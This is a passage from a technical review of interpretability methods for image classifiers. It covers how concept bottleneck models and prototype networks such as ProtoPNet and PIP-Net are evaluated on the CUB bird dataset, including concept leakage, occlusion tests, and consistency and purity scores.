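In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the species labels in CUB match the original labels for each picture about 82% of the time, or 84% counting only labels that the workers had marked as certain. In about 65% of the mismatches, the worker had marked a feature that the species label lacks, as with the white-tailed P, so hidden body parts explain only a minority of the mismatches. Some mismatches must be workers' mistakes, so a perfect observer might match the species labels a little more than 82% of the time, but 97% would be very hard to reach without recognizing the species.

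The same study trained a bottleneck model on the species labels and scored it against both sets. The model matched 94.6% of the species labels and 81.1% of the per-picture labels. A perfect class recognizer would match 100% and about 82%, so the scores are consistent with class recognition. They don't prove it, because a model trained on the per-picture labels matched only 80.0% of them. With labels this noisy, concept accuracy can't distinguish a class recognizer from a model that uses the right body part.

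A concept bottleneck's explanation is circular when the model infers the concepts from the class. The model is supposed to use beak color to identify the species, but it has already used the species to predict beak color. That prediction is still sensible if "yellow beak" describes the bird rather than the picture, since a birder who sees a goldfinch from behind also knows the color of its beak.

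### Covering the body part

A direct test is to hide the beak and check whether the output for "yellow beak" changes.

The earliest evidence came from a different method, saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output. In the examples that Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) give in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, the output for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the output for leg color did not depend on the leg. This was true with both joint and independent training. They warn that saliency methods may be poorly suited to these models, and they show example images but don't count how often the problem occurs.

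In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out body parts and measured the average change in the concept outputs, which range from 0 to 1. They compared covering the part a concept describes with covering an unrelated part.

| Data and model | Right part covered | Unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
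| Birds, concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes, ordinary bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Artificial shapes, ordinary bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |

(A concept embedding model passes f a list of numbers for each concept, not just one.)

The small changes are weaker evidence against the bird model than they seem. Covering a yellow beak should lower the output for "yellow beak", but the outputs for red, black and gray beaks should stay near zero. The 112 bird concepts fall into 28 groups, so if each bird has one feature from each group, even a perfect model's outputs would change by only about 0.25 on average. The artificial images had a square or a triangle in each position, so the most one would expect there is an average change of 0.5. The stronger evidence is that it hardly mattered which part of the bird the researchers covered. In one example, the model still predicted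 the color of a tail that they had blacked out.

The gap was wider for everyday scenes, where a concept is the presence of an object, such as a bowl, and the labels describe each picture separately. One would expect this if species-level labels were part of the problem, but the datasets also differ in many other ways.

Saralajew and colleagues located the evidence more precisely. They built a model in which each concept output depends on a single 33-by-33-pixel patch of an image 224 pixels wide, and checked how often that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the correct body part.

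| Body part | Trained on species labels | Trained on per-picture labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species labels, the model mostly used the head, even for concepts about wings and tails. The head is a good clue to the species, and the species determines every label. The 80% for head concepts is therefore less impressive, because a class recognizer that used only the head would also do well on them. With per-picture labels, the model used body parts more evenly, but it still almost never used tails or legs. These parts are small, and a hit also depends on how finely the model divides the image.

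They also blurred the body part that each concept describes. In a concept embedding model, this lowered the concept outputs by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area did. But blurring the body part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and the concept outputs would not have shown why.

### Class information in the decimals

A model can also pass class information to f through concept outputs that are individually correct. Researchers call this *leakage*. It occurs because the outputs are usually *soft*, meaning they can take any value between 0 and 1.

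Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, using concepts that carried no information about the task. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained g to output two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", for which the correct output was always 0. They then trained f to decide from g's outputs whether the digit was odd or even. With the true concept labels, f would have been 50% accurate, but with g's outputs it was 69% accurate.

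This happens because a soft output depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4". One digit might get 0.02 and another 0.001. Both mean "not a 4", but f can use the difference to tell the digits apart. This experiment used sequential training, so g never received any information about odd and even numbers.

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used concepts that had no meaning. They divided the space of possible images with random flat boundaries and defined each concept by which side of a boundary an image was on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones.

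| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no labels | Accuracy from soft outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

High task accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model's concepts are relevant to the task. The middle column also shows that the answers to a hundred arbitrary yes-or-no questions can describe an image fairly well.

Joint training adds a direct incentive for leakage. Margeloiu and colleagues trained X-ray models with only one concept each. The jointly trained models predicted arthritis severity with an average error of 0.44–0.50, compared with 0.59–0.80 for a predictor given the true value of that concept. Each model's concept output must therefore have contained information about severity that the concept itself does not.

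Rounding each output to 0 or 1 can remedy this, but it barely helps on CUB. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding brought accuracy back to about 50% on two artificial datasets with irrelevant concepts. On CUB, Saralajew and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the species from the concept outputs of a jointly trained model. It was 69.0% accurate with soft outputs and 68.5% with rounded ones. Each species has its own combination of labels, so a model that recognizes the class can still encode the species in zeros and ones.

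For comparison, they predicted the species from the workers' per-picture labels, and the best classifier reached 37.5% accuracy. A bottleneck could legitimately do better, because the labels contain mistakes and a soft output can record that a wing is only slightly striped. Still, the result suggests that much of the species information in a typical bottleneck comes from something other than the concepts.

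To find out where it comes from, the researchers restricted how much of the image each concept output could depend on, then measured how well a simple classifier could predict the species from the outputs.

| Area available to each output | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
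| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Concept accuracy fell along with the species information. Some of that drop is a real loss, since a tiny patch can't show the shape of a wing. But some of it is probably because the model was less able to recognize the species and infer the concepts from it, and concept accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. Joint training of the 33-pixel model raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The researchers caution that changing the patch size meant changing the network, which may have had other effects.

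If the list of concepts is incomplete, a model needs extra information to be accurate, and Saralajew and colleagues accept that this leakage can be harmless. They want researchers to find out where the accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

### Scores for impurity and leakage

Several newer scores aim to detect concept outputs that contain too much information. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, proposed the *oracle impurity score*. It starts with a table π(ĉ, c), whose entry in row i and column j is the AUROC of a small network that predicts the label of concept j from the output for concept i. A second table, π(c, c), uses the true label of concept i instead of the output. With k concepts, the score is

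(2/k) ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 0 means that each output predicts the other concepts exactly as well as its true label does. In a test on artificial data, the score was 0.05 for clean outputs and 0.23 for outputs that secretly encoded every other concept in their decimals. Four older measures of purity hardly changed or didn't change significantly.

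The *niche impurity score* measures how well the outputs that seem unrelated to a concept can together predict it. Researchers still use both scores to measure leakage, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026).

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, criticize the oracle score because it varies a lot from one calculation to the next and is well above zero even for models with rounded outputs. They replace it with two scores based on mutual information. For concept i and class y, *concepts-task leakage* is

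max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

which is the extra information that the output provides about the class, as a share of the total uncertainty H(y). *Interconcept leakage* does the same for the information that two concepts provide about each other. On CUB, the two scores had correlations of 0.72 and 0.67 with the damage that leakage does when someone replaces the model's concept outputs with the true labels. The correlation for oracle impurity was 0.44.

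*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses a third definition, I(y; ĉ | c), which is the information that the outputs ĉ add about the class y when all the true concepts c are already known.

The example with species P and Q provides a check on these scores, assuming ideal predictors. The table also includes *locality intervention*, a test by Raman and colleagues that measures the largest difference between a concept's outputs on two images with the same label for that concept. Its values here are averaged over the photos and concepts. The best result is 0 for every score except concept accuracy.

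| Score | Class recognizer, species labels | Accurate observer, species labels | Class recognizer, per-photo labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Oracle impurity | 0 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Concepts-task leakage | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Interconcept leakage | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| I(y; ĉ \| c) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Locality intervention | 0 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

With species labels, the class recognizer gets a perfect score on every metric in the table. Its outputs are identical to the labels, so comparing the two shows no difference. Oracle impurity and locality intervention even rate the accurate observer as worse than the class recognizer. Niche impurity isn't in the table, but it would also give the class recognizer the same value as the labels.

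With per-photo labels, most of the scores detect the class recognizer, and the accurate observer would get a perfect result on all of them. The failure therefore comes mainly from the labels rather than the formulas. However, I(y; ĉ | c) stays at 0 because the visible features in these six photos are enough to identify the species. It could rise above 0 on CUB, where the per-photo labels identify the species only 37.5% of the time. With species labels, it must be 0 for every model.

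Correcting the concept outputs by hand, as Parisini and colleagues do for their benchmark, has the same weakness. Corrections that come from species labels change nothing in a class recognizer that has identified the species correctly.

Covering body parts is the best of these tests for catching a class recognizer, because it doesn't use the concept labels to judge outputs. It needs only the location of each part, which CUB provides. But it can miss a class recognizer that relies on the head if the tested concepts are all about the head. Covering the head would change those outputs a lot and covering the tail would not, just as in a model that really looks at beaks. Testing concepts from every part of the body would expose the class recognizer, as would using the edited image pairs of Klotz and colleagues, which differ in a single attribute.

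In a stricter version of the test, Raman and colleagues searched for the worst possible change to the pixels outside a concept's region. On the artificial shapes, this could change a seven-layer model's outputs by the full range from 0 to 1, yet the same model did about as well as possible when the researchers simply covered the shapes. Networks are often sensitive to changes designed to fool them, so a bad result on the stricter test doesn't show that a model recognizes classes instead of concepts.

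### Concept directions and random pictures

Most networks have no bottleneck, so researchers look for concept directions in them after training. Koh and colleagues tried this with linear probes on their ordinary bird network. The probes got 9.3% of the concept labels wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. Since every bird of a species had the same concept labels, even the probes' correct answers could have come from recognizing the species.

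The best-known method of this kind is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. To test whether stripes matter to a network's idea of a zebra, a researcher collects a few dozen striped pictures and a similar number of random ones. A linear classifier learns to separate their activations at some layer, and the direction v at right angles to its boundary becomes the concept direction. For each zebra photo, the researcher then calculates

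S = ∇h(a) · v,

where a is the photo's activation and h is the network's output for "zebra". If S is positive, a small step toward "striped" makes the network more confident that the photo shows a zebra. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos with a positive S, so 170 out of 200 would give 0.85.

A high score means little by itself. A linear classifier can separate almost any few dozen examples in a space with enough dimensions, so even pictures with nothing in common will produce a direction. And if ∇h is nearly the same for every zebra photo, almost any direction will score close to 0 or 1. Researchers therefore fit the direction many times with different random pictures. They compare the scores with those of directions that separate one random set from another, and discard the concept if the difference isn't statistically significant.

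This removes directions that are no better than chance, but it wouldn't detect a class recognizer. If all the striped pictures happened to show zebras, v could point toward zebras. The score for "zebra" would be high every time, and far above the scores for random directions. Repeating the fit doesn't help, because only the random pictures change, so any accidental pattern in the few dozen striped ones affects every repetition. Fitting the direction again on striped shirts and striped fish would be a better check.

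## Prototype classifiers whose units are patches of training images

Each unit in a prototype classifier comes from a single training image, whereas a concept direction comes from a few dozen. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li et al., 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, which identifies a bird by comparing regions of its photo with regions of training photos, and explains the classification by showing the matching regions side by side. If a training photo shows a red throat, people will tend to take the unit to stand for "red throat", although the photo is only one instance of a red throat.

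### How a prototype gets its picture

An ordinary image network first turns a photo into a 7-by-7 grid, with a list of numbers for each region. A prototype is another list of the same length, and ProtoPNet has ten for each of the 200 species in CUB, the bird collection from the previous section. Training has three stages:

1. The network and the prototypes learn together. Besides the usual classification loss, one term pulls some region of each training photo toward at least one prototype of its species. Another pushes the photo's regions away from the prototypes of other species.
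2. The researchers replace each prototype with the nearest region from any training photo of its species. This step, *projection*, gives the prototype its picture.
3. They adjust the last layer, which multiplies the prototypes' scores by weights and adds them up to give a total for each species.

A prototype p gets a score for each region z of a new photo,

log[ (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) ],

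where ε is a small constant, and ProtoPNet keeps the highest of the 49 scores. In a photo of a red-bellied woodpecker, one prototype matched the head with a score of 6.5 and another matched the wing with 4.4.

After projection, the distance between a prototype and its source region is zero, so no other photo can score higher than the source. The score falls quickly with distance. If ε is 0.0001, an exact copy scores 9.2, a region at a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and one at a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. Regions from new photos may also be very close to a prototype, so not every prototype is necessarily a memorizing unit. But the training loss allows a prototype to match only a few photos. CUB has about 30 training photos per species, and each needs to be near only one of ten prototypes, so a prototype could be near just three photos.

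### Why accuracy can't test the claim

Chen and colleagues judged ProtoPNet mainly by its accuracy. On cropped bird photos it was 76–80% accurate, depending on the underlying network, and at most 3.5 percentage points below the same network without prototypes. They chose not to score individual units because the available collection of labeled concepts didn't suit bird species. Instead, they showed examples and reported that the patches nearest to a prototype generally had the same meaning.

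Accuracy on new photos rules out the extreme case in which every prototype responds only to the training image it came from. But it can't show what any one prototype stands for, because the classifier uses only the prototypes' scores, and the pictures are included only for the reader.

*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) shows that a prototype classifier can be accurate with pictures that make no sense as explanations. Baniecki and Biecek replaced the bird prototypes in ProtoViT, a later prototype classifier, with the nearest regions from photos of cars and then trained it a little further. Its accuracy at identifying birds fell from 87.2% to 85.7% in the best version and from 84.5% to 77.8% in the smallest. In one explanation from another version, a bird's eye matched a car headlight with a score of 3.23 out of 4. The network already represented the chosen car regions much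 like the original prototypes, so the small loss in the best version doesn't show that the original prototypes were meaningless.

A prototype can also combine two concepts without reducing accuracy. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of sorting cartoons by whether they contain a sun or a dog. A single prototype that responds to both would sort them perfectly, but someone who saw only its picture of a dog would misunderstand it.

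### Similar to the network, similar to people

For the explanations to work, image regions that the network represents similarly should also look similar to people, and vice versa. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that ProtoPNet can fail in both directions.

In one experiment, researchers took a correctly classified photo in which a head prototype matched the bird's head, and added noise too faint for people to notice but designed to move the match. The prototype then matched the bird's stomach with an even higher score, and the species prediction stayed correct. In tests on 200 photos per network, such noise moved at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of photos for one network and 93.0% for another. Training the networks to resist such noise lowered these rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points.

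Hoffmann and colleagues designed this noise to fool the network, but their other experiment used a more realistic fault. They applied heavy JPEG compression to the photos of 100 randomly chosen species, left the photos of the other 100 unchanged, and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. Compression leaves artifacts that people barely notice. When the researchers tested the network on uncompressed photos, the scores of the best-matching prototypes dropped sharply.

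| Underlying network | Accuracy, same compression as in training | Accuracy, no compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Only half the species differ between the two test sets, so accuracy on those species must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points. The prototypes were relying on the dataset's link between compression and species, although their pictures showed ordinary parts of birds. Compressing random photos of every species during training nearly closed the accuracy gap, but some prototype scores still changed in ways people would find odd.

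### Checking where a prototype lands

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, proposed two scores based on CUB's part locations, which annotators marked in each photo, unlike the species-level concept labels described earlier. For each test photo of the prototype's own species, they draw a 72-by-72-pixel box around the best match and list the parts inside it. Let aᵢ be the share of these photos in which part i is in the box. The prototype is consistent if

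max aᵢ ≥ 0.8,

and the *consistency score* is the share of prototypes that meet this condition. The *stability score* is the average share of photos in which the list of parts stays exactly the same after the researchers add random noise.

ProtoPNet's consistency was only 15–32%, depending on the underlying network, and its stability was 54–60%. Huang and colleagues attribute these low scores partly to the network's later layers, which lose information about where things are in the photo. Their model, which trains later layers to keep the spatial pattern of earlier ones, reached a consistency of 57–72%.

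They also found that more accurate models tended to have more consistent prototypes, but their results include clear exceptions, so accuracy is not a reliable measure of consistency. Five combined copies of ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, were 87.2% accurate with a consistency of 16.8%, while one copy of Huang and colleagues' model was 87.1% accurate with a consistency of 56.9%.

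Nauta and colleagues used a different score, *purity*, to test their own design, PIP-Net. They took the ten photos that matched a prototype most strongly, cut out a 32-by-32-pixel patch around each match, and measured how often the patches contained the center of the same part. PIP-Net skips projection and learns to assign two altered versions of the same patch to the same prototype. People choose pictures for its prototypes afterward.

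| Model | Accuracy | Purity, training photos | Purity, test photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet | 82.0% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 84.3% | 0.92 | 0.93 |

ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between species, was the most accurate model here, but its purity was well under half that of the best PIP-Net. Much of PIP-Net's advantage depends on the underlying network, since its purity was 0.92 with ConvNeXt and 0.63 with the older ResNet.

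Purity was no lower on test photos than on training photos. This is weak evidence against memorization in the models that use projection, because a prototype's source patch should be among its ten best matches in the training photos but can't be among those in the test photos.

### Right place, wrong reason

A prototype can match the right body part without representing the concept people see in its picture. Every photo of a red-throated species shows a red throat, so consistency can't distinguish a prototype for "red throat" from one for any throat. Purity doesn't measure color either. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a PIP-Net prototype that combines throat and head regions of different colors. Purity can also be too strict. Nauta and colleagues point out that a prototype for anything bright blue has a clear meaning but doesn't correspond to a single body part.

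The box used to measure consistency is about a third as wide as the photo, and a bird's eyes, beak, crown and throat are close together. A prototype that matched the beak in some photos and the throat in others could therefore count as consistent, because the box always included an eye. So could a prototype that responded to the background beside the head.

Both scores also assume that a prototype responds to the region where its match is strongest. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, argue that this is misleading, because a region's list of numbers can depend on the whole image. A prototype's strongest match could be at the throat even if the rest of the bird produced that match. Covering the throat, as in the tests of concept bottlenecks, would show whether the match depends on it.

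### Near copies of the source photo

None of these scores directly measures how many new examples a prototype recognizes. Consistency uses only the location of the best match in each photo, and every photo has one, however weak. Purity uses only the ten strongest matches. Stability compares a photo with a slightly noisy copy of itself, so even a prototype that has memorized a training example could pass.

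Suppose a species has 30 test photos that all show a red throat, and 10 of them are near copies of a prototype's source photo. A score above 3 counts as a strong match. The table compares three possible prototypes whose strong matches are all on the throat.

| Prototype | Strong matches | Best match on throat | Consistent? | Purity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 27 | 27 of 30 | Yes (0.90) | 1.0 | 0.90 |
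| Near copies only, weak matches on throat | 10 | 30 of 30 | Yes (1.00) | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Near copies only, weak matches elsewhere | 10 | 10 of 30 | No (0.33) | 1.0 | 0.33 |

Consistency penalizes the prototype whose weak matches land away from the throat, but the one whose weak matches still land on the throat scores even higher than the general prototype. All three have perfect purity. Recall, with a fixed threshold for a strong match, separates the general prototype from the other two, whose recall would fall to zero if near copies of the source were removed before testing.

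When there are fewer than ten near copies, purity has to include weaker matches. Nauta and colleagues note in *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (2023) that this happens with some rare prototypes on CUB. Purity can then lower the score of a memorizing prototype, but only if the weaker matches fall on other parts. On another dataset, they measured purity over every patch with a presence score above 0.5 and got 92%. This removes the limit of ten but still ignores photos in which the prototype should have responded and didn't.

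Newer evaluations mostly leave this gap open. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers and identifies the quality and number of prototypes as the main problem, along with a lack of standard evaluation. *OPAL* (2026) still reports consistency and stability, with scores of 50.5 and 75.9. It adds that the most consistent model in its comparison may lead partly because it was trained with outlines of body parts, so a high score may partly reflect training on a similar task.

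In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) applied 22 metrics to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. Their version of consistency covers photos of all species but counts only the five prototypes most active in each photo. A prototype that responds weakly to a photo is therefore usually left out of the calculation for that photo. Their other results suggest that ProtoPNet mainly represents general shapes and colors. They also tested Chen and colleagues' method for removing background prototypes and found that the remaining prototypes overlapped the background about as much as before.

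*Diverse by Design* (2026) uses *precision* and *recall* with other meanings. Precision is the share of prototypes that match at least one body part, and recall is the share of body parts that at least one prototype captures. Neither counts the photos in which a prototype misses its part. *Tell me why* (2025) applies the consistency and stability metrics to FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images with exact part locations. Because the birds are artificial, researchers could give many different birds the same throat and count how often a throat prototype responds.

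Some recent scores favor stored examples even more directly. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) explains a classification by retrieving similar training images, and rates the explanation partly by how closely those images resemble the new one. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of stored prototypes from 200 to 5,000 lowered two measures of visual difference, from 5.75 to 5.34 and from 3.39 to 3.18. A measure of how much image-specific detail the prototypes preserve rose from 1.06 to 1.28. Accuracy stayed between 96.63% and 96.69%. These results fit the model's stated aim, which is to find similar examples instead of general representatives of a class. But a larger collection will usually contain a closer match, so the best set of prototypes by these scores could be the whole training set.
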